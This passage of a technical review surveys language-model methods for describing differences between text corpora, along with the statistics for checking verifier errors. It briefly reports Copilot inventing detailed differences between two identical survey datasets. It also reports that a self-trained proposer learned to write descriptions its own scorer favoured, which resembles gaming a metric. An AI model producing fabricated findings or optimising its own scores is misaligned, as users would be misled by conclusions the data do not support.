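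One of the researchers also described ten clusters of Wikipedia sentences, to compare his descriptions with the system's. For each cluster, he read 20 sentences and wrote a description, then picked the best of the system's five descriptions. Based on crowdworkers' judgments, the system's descriptions had an average pairwise accuracy of 0.80 and his had 0.77. With only ten clusters, that is about a tie, and the system benefited from having an expert choose among its answers.

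Apart from the cluster comparison, these are examples the researchers chose to report. They show that the system can find things that matter to a dataset's users, but not how often it does.

### Proposers that read more

The 2023 successor system kept the basic design. Zhong and colleagues filled each prompt with a few texts from each corpus, varied the texts from prompt to prompt and stopped at 60 candidate descriptions. They added the user's goal to the prompt. They also tried training a proposer without descriptions written in advance. In this method, a model proposes several descriptions of a small group of texts, scores them itself and is then trained to produce the best-scoring one. This improved a smaller open model's descriptions of groups of four texts, but they could not apply the method to GPT-3 because they had no access to fine-tune that model.

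Proposers can now read far more text. *Trained Agentic Context Management* (Sandlund, 2026) tested GPT-5.4 with a limit of a million tokens, nearly 500 times that of the 2022 proposer. At 200 tokens per text, this limit fits about 2,500 texts from each of the two corpora, but an average corpus in the 2023 collection has about 17,000.

Newer systems use the extra capacity in different ways. Pope and colleagues sort prompts into groups on similar topics and show the proposer about 20 pairs of answers from one group at a time, and it writes one description per group. This keeps the subject roughly constant while the models differ. The 2022 system instead selected the texts that best separated the corpora.

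Kempf and colleagues use all the texts they have collected rather than a sample. In their comparison of two models, Gemini 2.5 Flash reads all 1,000 pairs of answers, one pair at a time, and lists the differences in each. The researchers replace the models' names with a placeholder, so that "Model A is more verbose" and "Model B is more verbose" will end up in the same group. A clustering program then groups similar differences, and Gemini summarises each group as one description. For each group, the researchers count how often the trait was attributed to each model, and they discard the group if neither model accounts for at least 65% of the cases.

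The simplest design gives a model both full corpora and asks for the main difference. Jiang and colleagues tested this with GPT-5 on pairs of corpora whose differences they knew. Some pairs contrasted film descriptions from one genre with those from other genres, and others contrasted chatbot answers with versions rewritten in a different tone. On a scale where 1 means the right answer and 0.5 a related one, GPT-5 averaged 0.90 for genres and 0.78 for tones. It needed no fine-tuning, text selection, blocked words or re-ranking.

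These cases are easy, however, because the difference runs through the whole corpus, so a handful of texts would probably reveal it. Jiang and colleagues also hid ten unusual texts, such as Croatian ones full of emojis, among 990 ordinary ones and asked a language model for surprising correlations. When they repeated the test with the same 1,000 texts in ten different orders, the model found the planted patterns in some orders and missed them in others, even at temperature zero. The model was searching a single corpus, but a proposer looking for a rare difference between two corpora has the same problem.

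### Reasons to keep a separate verifier

Methods originally used a separate verifier because models had short context windows, but small corpora now fit in context. A better reason today is that language models are bad at counting over long inputs. To establish that a predicate is true of 30% of A and 10% of B, a model has to judge every text and keep a tally.

Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues (2025) built the *Oolong* benchmark to test this skill. In one part, models read many short, easily classified texts in a single input and answer questions such as which class is most common. Most models scored below 50% when the input reached 128,000 tokens. The researchers then labeled every text with its correct class, so that models only had to find and count the labels. Scores rose by 0.8 to 10.9 points for the four models tested this way, so classification was not the main difficulty. Bertsch and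 colleagues point out that a program could in theory have a model label each text separately and then count the labels. A verifier that judges one text at a time works this way.

More recent models have the same weakness. Sandlund found that GPT-5.4's score on questions of this kind fell from 0.72 with 10,000 tokens of text to 0.48 with 320,000. A much smaller model, trained to split the text among copies of itself that each handled at most 8,000 tokens, scored 0.47 at the longer length. The test had only 30 questions per length, and newer models may count better. But dividing up the text also helps strong models. In *Recursive Agent Harnesses* (2026), GPT-5 scored 59% on 199 such questions when it read the whole text at once, and a coding agent scored 72%. Such an agent could write its own loop to check every text, so the verifier may become a step in a program that the proposer runs.

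*Understanding Autonomous Driving Datasets by Describing Differences between Image Subsets* (2026) keeps the 2022 split between proposing and ranking because current models still cannot compare large image collections directly. Its proposer receives 20 images from each dataset per round, and a ranker then scores the descriptions on the full datasets.

Another reason to test descriptions is that a proposer asked for a difference nearly always supplies one. Pope and colleagues compared three models with modified versions of themselves, obtaining one description for each of 135 groups of prompts. For a model trained on another model's reasoning, an average of 108 of the 135 descriptions passed a test on held-out answers. For a model with ten edited facts, 41 passed. For a model trained to forget Harry Potter, none did. Some of the descriptions that failed may describe real differences too small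 for the test to detect. Without the test, though, a reader would have had 135 descriptions for each model and no way to tell that those for the third had no support.

Descriptions can also fit the evidence less well when a model condenses many observations into a few sentences. Jiang and colleagues suspect that this is why language-model proposers did worse when they compared one model with nine others. A short sentence that covers hundreds of differences may be too general to describe anything distinctive. Kempf and colleagues therefore use a judge to check the descriptions against the same 1,000 pairs the proposer read, and drop any that the pairs do not support.

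A verifier can encourage descriptions that combine several claims. One description in Pope and colleagues' study says that a model reasons step by step, sets explicit ethical limits and emphasizes transparency. They explain that their test rewards descriptions that help to identify the model, and several clues identify it better than one. The description passes as a whole, but the test does not show which of its claims are true. The 2022 system's crude rule of stopping at the first comma prevented most such combinations.

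Descriptions need to be tested on texts the proposer has not read, so some texts must be held out even when the proposer could read both corpora in full. Kempf and colleagues therefore hold out another 500 prompts, and their judge scores the surviving descriptions on the answers to those prompts.

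## Giving the system a goal for the comparison

A description can pass a test on held-out texts and still be useless. In an example from Zhong and colleagues, someone compares essays that received high scores (A) with essays that received low ones (B) to learn which writing style works. The description "achieves higher scores" has a rate difference of 1, the highest possible, because it is true of every essay in A and none in B, but it only restates how the user sorted the essays. "Argues for abortion" could also have a large rate difference if the better writers happened to pick that subject, but it has nothing to do with style. A search for the largest rate difference would not exclude either description.

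The 2023 paper therefore adds a written goal as an input alongside the two corpora. It calls the task D5, after the five Ds in "goal driven discovery of distributional differences via language descriptions". A goal describes where the data came from, how A and B differ by construction, who is asking and what they want to understand. The proposer takes the goal as input along with up to 25 texts from each corpus. The verifier doesn't receive the goal, so relevance to the goal depends entirely on the proposer.

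A D5 description has to be valid, meaning that it has a real rate difference, and relevant. Raters score relevance from 0 to 2. For the essays, the rubric gives these examples:

- 2, relevant: "write in first person" is a feature of style.
- 1, indirectly relevant: "use the word 'I'" is not quite a style, but it points to one.
- 0, irrelevant: "argue for abortion".

Zhong and colleagues also rated novelty and significance on the same scale. Novelty is how hard the description would be to think of in five minutes for someone who knows the goal but hasn't seen the texts. For an airline manager who compares bad reviews with good ones, "contain more negative language" scores 0, "complain about the crew members" scores 1 and "mention a language barrier with the crew members" scores 2. Significance is how much the user gains by learning the description. A retailer can act on "says the wrench is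 missing" but not on an accusation of selling a bad product.

### SynD5, a test with a decoy

To check whether a system follows its goal, Zhong and colleagues needed corpora with a known right answer and a tempting wrong one. They had GPT-4 and Claude write 54,000 texts, each combining one of 14 topics, one of nine genres and one of seven languages. One example is a rap in French about a sports team recruiting athletes. They used these texts to build SynD5, a set of 300 problems that each compare two groups of ten texts.

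In each problem, A and B differ on two dimensions, and the goal concerns only one of them. For example, if the goal is to compare topics, 60%, 80% or 100% of the texts in A might be about sport, and the same share of B about art. Every text in A is also in English, and every text in B is in French. The right answer is "is sports-related". "Is in English" is true and easier to notice, but it counts as wrong because it doesn't describe a topic.

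The researchers tested two proposers, text-davinci-003 (a GPT-3 model from November 2022) and GPT-4 (March 2023). In the runs without a goal, the prompt said only that the user wanted to know how A differs from B. Each system gave one answer per problem. With a verifier, this was the candidate with the largest estimated rate difference, and without one it was a random candidate. Claude 1.3 then judged whether the answer meant the same as the reference:

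| System | With goal | Without goal |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, with verifier | 27% | 15% |
| text-davinci-003, with verifier | 12% | 2% |
| GPT-4, no verifier | 8% | 5% |
| text-davinci-003, no verifier | 4% | 1% |

The goal adds 10 to 12 percentage points with a verifier but only 3 without, likely because the verifier ranks the decoy higher. The two sets of texts differ completely in language, so a candidate about language will usually beat one about a topic that only 60% or 80% of the texts share. The goal helps by keeping candidates about language off the list. A single one that gets through could be enough for the system to get the problem wrong, which may also lower the scores in the runs with a goal.

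The marking is strict, which helps explain why the best score is only 27%. An answer that is merely related to the correct one gets no credit, and the instructions to Claude give "sports" and "sports team recruiting new members" as an example of such a pair. With related answers also counted, GPT-4 with a verifier scored 53% when given the goal and 43% without it, while text-davinci-003 scored 46% and 23%. The researchers also built a version from New York Times articles, which differ in broad topic, such as politics, and in the country they cover. Under the strict marking, GPT-4 with a verifier scored 55% on this version when given the goal and 28% without it.

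So the absolute figures depend heavily on how finely the benchmark divides its topics. The comparisons between systems are more dependable, because all eight had the same problems and the same judge, and the test is hard enough to leave plenty of room for their scores to differ. The ranking also stayed the same with a different judge. A goal raised the score in every case but one. When related answers were accepted, GPT-4 without a verifier scored 24% with or without a goal. The two proposers date from 2022 and 2023, so the table is a poor guide to how well a current model would do.

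### OpenD5 and the relevance ratings

SynD5's goals are simple and its texts are artificial. To collect more realistic problems, Zhong and colleagues spent nine months going through survey papers, course materials, a decade of computational linguistics proceedings and public datasets. The resulting dataset, OpenD5, has 675 problems and 4.4 million distinct texts. The problems include comparing lies with honest statements in games of Diplomacy, Drake's rap lyrics with Kanye West's, and descriptions of successful startups with those of failed ones. Of the 675 problems, 278 come from social science, 169 from the humanities, 131 from machine learning, 87 from business and 10 from health.

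Each corpus has an exploration half, which the system may read, and a held-out validation half. No list of correct answers exists, so evaluators can judge the descriptions a system produces but cannot count the ones it missed. The researchers wrote the goals themselves and admit they were guessing what specialists would want to know, since they had no research expertise in most of these fields outside machine learning.

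They used 100 of the problems to test whether a goal makes descriptions more relevant. For each, they drew two candidates that text-davinci-003 had written with the goal and two that it had written without. Three of the researchers then rated all 400, not knowing which were which:

| Relevance | With goal | Without goal |
|---|---|---|
| 2, relevant | 79% | 52% |
| 1, indirectly relevant | 9% | 16% |
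| 0, irrelevant | 12% | 32% |
| Average score | 1.68 | 1.20 |

The raters agreed only moderately (their kappa was 0.56, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect), but each rater's scores were clearly higher with the goal. The gain was smaller among outside raters. GPT-4's average ratings were 1.49 with the goal and 1.12 without, and crowdworkers' were 1.56 and 1.44. The crowdworkers' ratings barely correlated with the researchers' own (0.10), which suggests either that the crowdworkers were careless or that outsiders find it hard to judge relevance to a technical goal.

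No verifier had checked these candidates, so the ratings show that a goal keeps the proposer on the subject, but not whether it makes the descriptions true more often. When the researchers ran the full system on OpenD5, they steered it further with example descriptions for each problem, which they had picked from ones GPT-3 wrote. The relevance of the 3,296 results is therefore partly due to the researchers' choices.

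### Training a proposer on its own best guesses

Zhong and colleagues designed their self-training method for problems like these, which have no reference answers for a proposer to imitate. Checking a description is easier than generating one, so the proposer learns from its own best-scoring descriptions instead.

They tried the method on Flan-T5, an open model, with much smaller problems. They sorted the OpenD5 texts into 4,503 clusters of similar texts and built each problem from two clusters, taking four texts from each. In their simplified example, one group is "dog, cat, pig, cow", the other is "phone, laptop, desk, cup", and a good description is "mentions an animal". For each of 30,000 such problems, Flan-T5 wrote eight descriptions and estimated each one's rate difference on the eight texts. The researchers then fine-tuned it to produce the best description.

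On corpora held out of training, the average rate difference rose from 0.22 to 0.37 when the model scored the descriptions, and from 0.07 to 0.10 when crowdworkers judged them. The second gain is statistically significant (p = 0.02) but only a fifth the size of the first, so the model probably learned in large part to write descriptions that it would itself score highly. A better verifier might narrow this gap, but the training would still reward only the rate difference. Applied to the essays, it would reward the description "achieves higher scores". Zhong and colleagues note that their procedure ignores relevance, and they leave open how to trade relevance off against validity.

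### What a goal can hide

A user who gives the system a goal may miss differences they weren't looking for. The 2022 system had no goal when it found that the "subjective" sentences in the SUBJ dataset were film reviews and the "objective" ones were plot summaries. If someone had asked it how subjective and objective language differ, a proposer that kept to the question might have left this out.

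There is some evidence that this happens to people. The biologists Itai Yanai and Martin Lercher invented a dataset for *A hypothesis is a liability* (2020), with the body mass index and daily step count of 1,786 people. They asked one group of students to consider three specific hypotheses, for example that men and women differ in their average number of steps. They asked the other group only what it concluded from the data. Plotting steps against body mass index showed a picture of a gorilla. Students without hypotheses were almost five times as likely to find it, according to the follow-up paper, *The data-hypothesis conversation* (2021).

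Critics replied in *The data-hypothesis relationship* (2021) that failing to see an irrelevant gorilla is hardly the same as missing a scientific insight, and compared it to a meteorologist overlooking a gorilla-shaped cloud. *Data bias* (2021) goes further, arguing that data have no importance without a question or theory, just as a falling apple means nothing until someone asks why it falls. This is close to the case for D5, where a description's value depends on what the user wants to know. But the SUBJ discovery changed what a good score on that dataset means, so it would have mattered to anyone using the dataset, whatever their question.

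A goal such as "compare the writing styles" is also much looser than three ready-made hypotheses, so the loss may be smaller. In the OpenD5 ratings, novelty rose from 0.97 to 1.24 with a goal, although the raters agreed less about novelty than about relevance (kappa 0.37). Neither benchmark measures this loss directly. In SynD5, the system is supposed to ignore the most conspicuous difference between A and B, so leaving it out counts as a success. A cautious user could run the proposer both with and without the goal. At 2023 prices, a run cost about $2.40 per problem with the most expensive models.

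A goal also usually reveals where the texts come from, which creates a risk that the model will base the differences it reports on prior associations with those groups. Big Muddy's *LLMs are great at giving the expected shape of an answer* (2026) describes a test of Microsoft Copilot by the epidemiologist Adam Kucharski. He simulated 2,000 free-text survey responses, labelled them "US", labelled an exact copy "UK" and shuffled the two together. Copilot produced a detailed analysis of how the countries differed. Frailey (2026) suspected national stereotypes and replaced the names with labels such as "country one", but Copilot still reported differences, so hiding the countries' names is not enough to prevent false differences. A verifier that judges each text without its label would catch this error, since any predicate has a rate difference of 0 between identical corpora.

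### Later systems that take a question

Grouping the texts of a single corpus raises the same issue, because one set of news articles can be sorted by topic, country or tone. Wang, Shang and Zhong (2023), in *Goal-Driven Explainable Clustering via Language Descriptions*, put the user's goal in the proposer's prompt and had it list predicates to define possible clusters. In blind comparisons, the researchers found the method's descriptions more relevant than those of LDA clusters 51% of the time and less relevant 13%. The proposer still sometimes strayed from the goal. For example, when asked to sort the types of argument in a debate about spanking, it proposed a cluster that "employs rhetorical questions".

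Newer clustering systems accept similar guidance. *Agentic Clustering* (2026) lets users describe in their own words what to group the texts by. In *ClusterFusion* (2025), adding domain knowledge and the user's preferences to the prompts raised accuracy on one specialised dataset from 53.8% to 66.0%.

*Latent Factor Models Meets Instructions* (Xie, Khot and colleagues, 2025) gives the language model a smaller task. The model reads one document at a time and notes only properties relevant to the goal, such as the kind of film a customer seems to like. A small embedding model then estimates which properties apply to which documents, and a statistical procedure groups properties that often occur together. Human raters preferred the results 1.8 times as often as those of the best alternative. The researchers also used the groupings to recommend films from conversations. The right film was among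 the method's top 20 suggestions in 21% to 24% of cases, compared with less than 4% for TopicGPT, a system that uses language models throughout and was prompted with the same goal. However, a baseline that presumably suggests the most common films reached 21%, so the groupings added little.

Other systems start from a question. In *Leveraging Language Models for Interpretable Analysis of Narratives in a Large Corpus* (2025), the user names an area of interest, one model writes multiple-choice questions about it, and another answers them for every selected document. Transluce's *Docent Agent* works on the logs of AI agents. One sample request is to explain why GPT-5.1 Codex does worse than GPT-5 Codex, an older coding model. The agent looks for tasks on which the newer model scores lower, compares its failed runs with the older model's successful ones on the same tasks, and checks whether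 the failures it found account for the gap. According to Transluce, the comparison is a Python script that users can read, edit and rerun, and the report cites the runs behind each claim. The script defines the goal much more specifically than a sentence in a prompt would, and readers can see from it how the agent interpreted the request.

Xu and colleagues found that some goals may not belong in the prompt. Their users want differences that hold within certain groups of texts, such as how the parties in Congress differ when they discuss policy, excluding procedural talk about scheduling. The researchers first labelled each text in the prompt with its group, but this did not consistently improve the results, even with GPT-5.4.

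Xu and colleagues then built the goal into the statistics. Their system uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each text as a few active features out of thousands, and selects the features that best predict whether a text belongs to A or B. Before this selection, they subtract from each feature its average within the text's group, and do the same with the A-or-B label. A feature that only separates policy from procedure then no longer helps predict the label. They also give texts from rare groups more weight. They tested this on planted differences between summaries of bills, scoring 1 for recovering the right description and 0.5 for a related one. When the relevant topics were rarest in A, the average score rose from 0.39 to 0.73. Prompting with the group labels scored 0.06.

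The subtraction works only if a difference has the same direction in every group. If one party talks more about a subject before 2011 and the other talks more about it afterwards, the two effects cancel out. For such cases, Xu and colleagues let each feature have a separate effect in each group, which raised the score from 0.48 to 0.60 in a second test. This version did no better than the ordinary method when the problem was rare groups, so the user has to know which problem to expect.

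On real data, they compared classroom transcripts of teachers who were good and bad at helping pupils with mathematical errors. The adjusted method took into account how much of the lesson was spent managing behaviour. The ordinary method's descriptions included using "management language to enforce compliance", while the adjusted method picked out teachers who had pupils explain concepts to one another. Across the classroom and congressional data, experts gave the descriptions that only the adjusted method found an average of 3.10 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 2.50 for those that only the ordinary method found. Those averages cover just five descriptions per method, with two experts for each dataset.

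## Testing whether a description holds

A goal can keep a system's descriptions on topic, but it can't make them true. The verifier has to check whether they are true, and it makes mistakes. Pope and colleagues treat their verifier as a noisy measuring device. The comparison is useful because statisticians have long known how to work with imperfect instruments such as medical tests.

The verifier's *sensitivity*, $s$, is how often it marks a text yes when the text fits the predicate. Its *specificity*, $t$, is how often it marks a text no when the text does not fit.

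### How verifier errors distort the rate difference

Suppose that a predicate is true of a share $a$ of the texts in A. The verifier marks yes for a share $s$ of those texts and, wrongly, for a share $1-t$ of the others. The measured rate is therefore

$$a' = s\,a + (1-t)(1-a) = (s+t-1)\,a + (1-t).$$

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use this formula for a language model that grades another model's answers. The same formula gives the measured rate $b'$ in B. If $s$ and $t$ are the same in both corpora, the constant $1-t$ drops out of the subtraction:

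$$a'-b' = (s+t-1)(a-b).$$

For a predicate true of 30% of A and 10% of B, a verifier with $s = t = 0.9$ would measure 34% and 18%. The difference would shrink from 20 to 16 percentage points, and the ratio would shrink proportionally more, from 3 to about 1.9.

The factor $s+t-1$ is known as Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect verifier and 0 for one that answers at random. Accuracy is a poor substitute. If a predicate is true of 10% of texts, a verifier that always answers no is right 90% of the time, but its J is 0 and it would never detect a difference. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) describes the opposite case, a judge that accepts nearly every answer and looks accurate because most answers are correct.

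Since J is never more than 1, equal errors can't enlarge a difference, and they can't create one. Unequal errors can do both. Let the predicate be true of 10% of the texts in each corpus, and let the sensitivity be 0.9 in each, but let the verifier wrongly mark yes for 15% of the non-fitting texts in A and only 5% of those in B. The measured rates are

$$a' = 0.9(0.10) + 0.15(0.90) = 0.225, \qquad b' = 0.9(0.10) + 0.05(0.90) = 0.135,$$

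a difference of 0.09 where there is none. With 1,000 texts on each side, that is about five standard errors from zero, so any ordinary significance test would pass it. Adding texts would only make the false result look more certain.

Errors are likely to be unequal because false positives generally depend on what else a text contains, which probably differs between A and B. Modarressi, Spiess and Venugopal (2025), in *Causal Inference on Outcomes Learned from Text*, give the example of a model that marks every text about a vehicle as a text about cars. If A has more texts about boats than B, "talks about cars" will pass. People make similar mistakes. In their instructions for crowdworkers, Zhong and colleagues warned that a passenger who praises the staff and enjoyed the flight has not mentioned a good breakfast. A careless reader would mark more texts as mentioning one in whichever corpus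 has the happier passengers.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a test in which such errors reversed a real difference. The two corpora were answers to biology exam questions by two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, and the predicate was that the answer is correct. According to the answer key, Gemma was right 4.8 percentage points more often than Qwen. Two larger models acting as judges rated Gemma 12.7 and 11.5 points below Qwen. One judge had a J of 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's. Grading biology answers is harder than spotting a complaint about legroom, so this is closer to a worst case than a typical one.

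The broadest evidence comes from *Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025), which collected 37 social science labelling tasks with existing human labels. It tested 2,361 differences between groups of texts, such as whether Conservative manifestos take right-wing economic positions more often than Labour ones, first with the human labels and then with labels from each of 18 language models. When the human labels showed no significant difference, GPT-4o's labels showed one 26% of the time. When the human labels showed a significant difference, GPT-4o's labels missed it 32% of the time and reversed it 4% of the time. With both situations weighted equally, GPT-4o's labels led to the wrong conclusion 31% of the time, and the other large models did about as badly.

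The 26% is the most worrying figure for anyone who uses a verifier. If errors were equal in both groups, false positives should have stayed near the 5% that the significance test allows, and random labels did produce only 8%. Unequal errors probably caused the rest. Some of the disagreement is less serious, because errors were most common when the human result was close to the significance threshold. The models also date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. But on one task, Baumann and colleagues found highly accurate labels, with an F1 score of 0.93, that still led to the wrong conclusion half the time.

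They also found that a user can usually get a description to pass by trying different verifiers. For 94% of the hypotheses with no significant difference in the human labels, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant difference.

### The human check of the D5 descriptions

Zhong and colleagues hand-picked the 21 descriptions for their human check. They wanted descriptions that were relevant to the goal, typical of the system's uses, easy to judge without expertise and likely to reach significance with fewer than 200 texts. Thirteen held up at a false discovery rate of 10%. Because the researchers selected for these qualities, the result is weak evidence about the system's other 3,275 descriptions. The remaining eight may still be true, since a sample this small can easily miss a modest difference.

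Across the descriptions they report, the verifier's rate differences had a rank correlation of 0.71 with those from human ratings. So the verifier is a fair guide to which differences are larger, although a correlation based on so few descriptions is imprecise. It is a poor guide to how large they are. The main text of the paper tabulates five, and the verifier's figure is higher in every case:

| Description | Verifier | People |
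|---|---|---|
| argues for fair treatment of immigrants (Obama against Trump) | 0.35 | 0.16 |
| refers to illegal immigrants as criminals (Trump against Obama) | 0.19 | 0.09 |
| has an informal tone (sentences on which one classifier fails) | 0.24 | 0.08 |
| mentions lack of legroom (low-cost airline) | 0.38 | 0.16 |
| mentions children or family (happy moments written by women) | 0.11 | 0.08 |

Equal errors can't explain this, because they would have made the verifier's figures too small. The other possible explanations below are all inferences from the set-up.

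One possible reason for the gap between the verifier's scores and people's ratings is that the verifier scored the exploration half of each corpus, which also supplied the proposer's samples, while people rated held-out texts. A description chosen because it did well on certain texts will tend to do worse on new ones. This effect is probably too small to be the main cause. For legroom, the reported p-value implies a standard error of about 0.03 in the verifier's figure. The largest overestimate among 60 candidates would typically be a little over two standard errors, or 0.06, compared with a gap of 0.22.

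The human answers were also on a graded scale, with "certainly yes" counted as 1, "likely yes" as 0.75, "likely no" as 0.25 and "certainly no" as 0. If every crowdworker had chosen only the two "likely" answers, a yes-or-no difference of 0.38 would have shrunk to 0.19, close to the 0.16 calculated from the human answers. But the instructions discouraged neutral answers. The researchers had also fine-tuned the verifier on crowdworkers' average ratings, so it may have learned to give intermediate scores as well.

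A third possible explanation is that the verifier made more errors on one airline's texts than on the other's. If it counted any complaint about a seat as a complaint about legroom, it would have done so more often for the low-cost airline. To tell these explanations apart, people would have to give yes-or-no answers for the same exploration texts.

### Testing for any difference first

Modarressi and colleagues propose a procedure whose conclusions hold even if the language model makes errors. They designed it for randomised trials in which the outcome is text, such as patients' accounts of how they feel on a new drug. Random assignment means a confirmed difference is an effect of the treatment. The procedure works the same way on other corpora, but a difference there may have some other cause.

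The first step is to test whether the two groups of texts differ at all. The researchers split the texts at random into a training half and a held-out half. A language model reads the training texts with their group labels, then guesses the group of each held-out text. If it guesses correctly more often than it would by always naming the larger group, the texts must contain some information about their group.

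To find out whether the improvement could be luck, they shuffle the true labels of the held-out texts many times and score the same guesses against each shuffled set. With $B$ shuffles, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of shuffles on which the guesses do at least as well}}{1 + B}.$$

If A and B came from the same source, the true labels would be just another shuffle, and the guesses would be no more likely to fit them best than any other shuffle. A poor model may fail to detect a difference, but it won't raise the false alarm rate. The systems of 2022 and 2023 did not include this test.

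As a demonstration, one team member sorted 200 econometrics abstracts by whether they matched that person's research interests. Gemini 1.5 Pro classified 86% of the 100 held-out abstracts correctly, while always answering "no match" would have been right for 71%. None of 10,000 shuffles reached 86%.

Gemini then proposed five themes from the training half, each with a scale from 0 to 3. Another team member scored the held-out abstracts on these scales, and Gemini scored both halves. The differences in average score between the matching and the non-matching abstracts were:

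| Theme | Gemini, training half | Gemini, held-out half | Person, held-out half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal effects | 1.95 | 1.53 | 1.21 |
| New methods | 0.36 | 0.66 | 0.38 |
| Microeconomic context | 0.64 | 0.17 | −0.34 |
| Financial markets and time series | −1.40 | −0.72 | −0.39 |
| Networks and auctions | −0.29 | −0.10 | −0.04 |

This comparison separates two problems that the D5 figures combine, overfitting and verifier error. Gemini scored both the training half and the held-out half, and four of the five differences shrink between them, as one would expect from overfitting. When a person scores the same texts on the same scale as Gemini, four differences shrink again and the microeconomic one changes sign. Only the scoring can account for these changes. Modarressi and colleagues call the model's and the person's findings similar, which is fair for the other four. However, the human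 scores come from one person, who scored 100 abstracts and may also have made mistakes. Gemini's exaggeration of the differences makes it more plausible that verifier error also contributed to the D5 gap.

The last step asks how much of the difference the themes capture. A simple classifier that used only the five human scores was right for 85% of the held-out abstracts. The trivial guess was right for 71% and Gemini, with the full texts, for 86%, so the *completeness* of the themes is

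$$\frac{85-71}{86-71} = 93\%.$$

Completeness was 67% with Gemini's scores instead of the person's, and 13% with a topic model. These percentages are imprecise because a single abstract changes completeness by nearly seven points. They also depend on the benchmark. If Gemini had missed a difference when it guessed the groups, themes that left it out would still count as complete.

### What has to stay on one side of the split

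When A and B come from language models, held-out answers protect against overfitting to particular prompts only if they come from prompts that the proposer has not seen. Suppose that each model answers ten prompts 50 times, and that nearly all of model A's answers to a prompt about breakfast mention oatmeal, while none of model B's do. If the answers are split in half at random, about 25 of A's oatmeal answers go to the proposer and about 25 are among A's 250 held-out answers, so "mentions oatmeal" passes easily. The description is true of the answers to those ten prompts, but only one prompt supports it as a general difference between the models. If all the answers to a prompt are kept on the same side of the split, the held-out half contains five prompts that the proposer has never seen, and the description fails on them.

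The same rule applies to several reviews by one passenger or several passages from one speech. Even after a correct split, the significance test may count near-copies as separate evidence. If $m$ answers to the same prompt have a correlation of $\rho$, the variance of the measured rate grows by a factor of $1+(m-1)\rho$. With 50 answers per prompt and a correlation of 0.5, 500 answers carry about as much information as 20 independent ones. A test should therefore treat the prompt as the unit, for example by averaging over the answers to each prompt first. For a fixed budget, adding prompts usually helps more than adding answers per prompt.

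People can also leak information across the split. A user who sees the held-out results, rewrites the proposer's prompt and tests again on the same texts is using those texts as training data. Modarressi and colleagues suggest that a third party keep the held-out half until the analyst commits to a list of descriptions. Until then, the analyst may drop, reword or add descriptions. In a trial of job training, for instance, the analyst could remove "mentions having attended a training programme", which would pass the test but reveal nothing about the programme's effects. Modarressi and colleagues prefer this to registering every step in advance, because a language model may give different output on a rerun.

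### Testing many descriptions at once

If A and B came from the same source, a test at the 5% level would still pass about three of 60 candidates. The usual remedy is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the false discovery rate. This rate is the expected share of false findings among those declared significant. The user chooses the limit $q$, sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest and compares the one at rank $i$ with $iq/m$. The user then finds the largest rank whose p-value is no higher than its threshold and keeps the descriptions at ranks 1 through that one.

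For five descriptions and $q = 0.05$, the thresholds rise in steps of 0.01:

| Rank | p-value | Threshold | At or below threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.01 | yes |
| 2 | 0.012 | 0.02 | yes |
| 3 | 0.021 | 0.03 | yes |
| 4 | 0.041 | 0.04 | no |
| 5 | 0.30 | 0.05 | no |

Three descriptions pass the corrected test, whereas an uncorrected test at 0.05 would have kept four. The stricter Bonferroni correction, which compares every p-value with 0.05 divided by five, would have kept only the first. It limits the chance of even one false finding, which is more caution than most exploratory work needs.

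Duplicates weaken the protection. Zhong and colleagues report that their system sometimes repeats itself, for example by listing complaints about rude airline staff twice in slightly different words. Suppose the list gains five paraphrases of the first description in the table, each with a p-value of 0.001. There are now ten p-values, and 0.041 has rank nine, with a threshold of 0.045. The fourth description now passes, although its p-value has not changed. The procedure still controls the share of false findings in the whole list, but that share rises if a reader merges the six versions of the first description into one. Merging duplicates before testing is safer. Pope and colleagues, who use the procedure at $q = 0.05$ in their blinded test of modified models, merge similar descriptions afterwards.

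The procedure also assumes the p-values are correct, so it can't detect verifier error. For legroom, the verifier's p-value was about $10^{-45}$, while the one from human ratings was 0.001. The D5 system kept only descriptions with a verifier p-value below 0.001. Even if it tested 60 candidates in each direction for all 675 problems, chance alone would have produced about 81 false descriptions, or 2.5% of the 3,296 it kept. If many more than that are false, verifier error is the more likely cause.

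### Correcting the verifier with human labels

A small sample of human labels can reveal how often the verifier is wrong, and the user can then correct for it. One method solves the first formula of this section for the true rate:

$$a = \frac{a' + t - 1}{s + t - 1}.$$

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which epidemiologists have used since 1978. In the example of a false difference, it gives $(0.225-0.15)/0.75 = 0.10$ for A and $(0.135-0.05)/0.85 = 0.10$ for B, so the difference disappears.

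This works only if the user measures the errors separately in each corpus. Someone who pooled the human labels would estimate a false-positive rate of 10% for both corpora and divide the measured difference by 0.8, which would move it from 0.09 to 0.11, further from the truth. In Fiedler's biology test, a shared correction likewise moved one judge's estimate from −0.127 to −0.330, although the true value was +0.048. Separate corrections gave −0.002, but the 95% interval, from −0.64 to 0.53, was too wide to be useful because dividing by a J close to zero magnifies every uncertainty.

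Modarressi and colleagues use *prediction-powered inference*, which corrects the measured rates by subtraction instead of division. The verifier scores every held-out text, and a person scores a random subset from each corpus. For A and B separately, the method subtracts from the measured rate the average amount by which the verifier's scores exceed the person's. In the invented example, the excess is 0.125 in A and 0.035 in B, so the correction again removes the whole 0.09. The result is unbiased whatever mistakes the verifier makes, provided that the human labels are right. A refined version, which gives the verifier less weight when it is less reliable, was the only method that got the sign right in the biology test, but its estimate of about 0.15 was too large.

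The verifier makes the estimate more precise than human labels alone only if it is accurate enough. Suppose people label 100 texts from each corpus in the same example, and the verifier labels an unlimited number. The corrected difference has a standard error of 0.043, compared with 0.042 from the human labels alone. If the verifier had a sensitivity of 0.98 and wrongly marked yes for only 1% of non-fitting texts, the standard error would fall to 0.015, as if people had labelled eight times as many texts. Running a poor verifier on more texts doesn't help, because the remaining uncertainty comes from the human sample.

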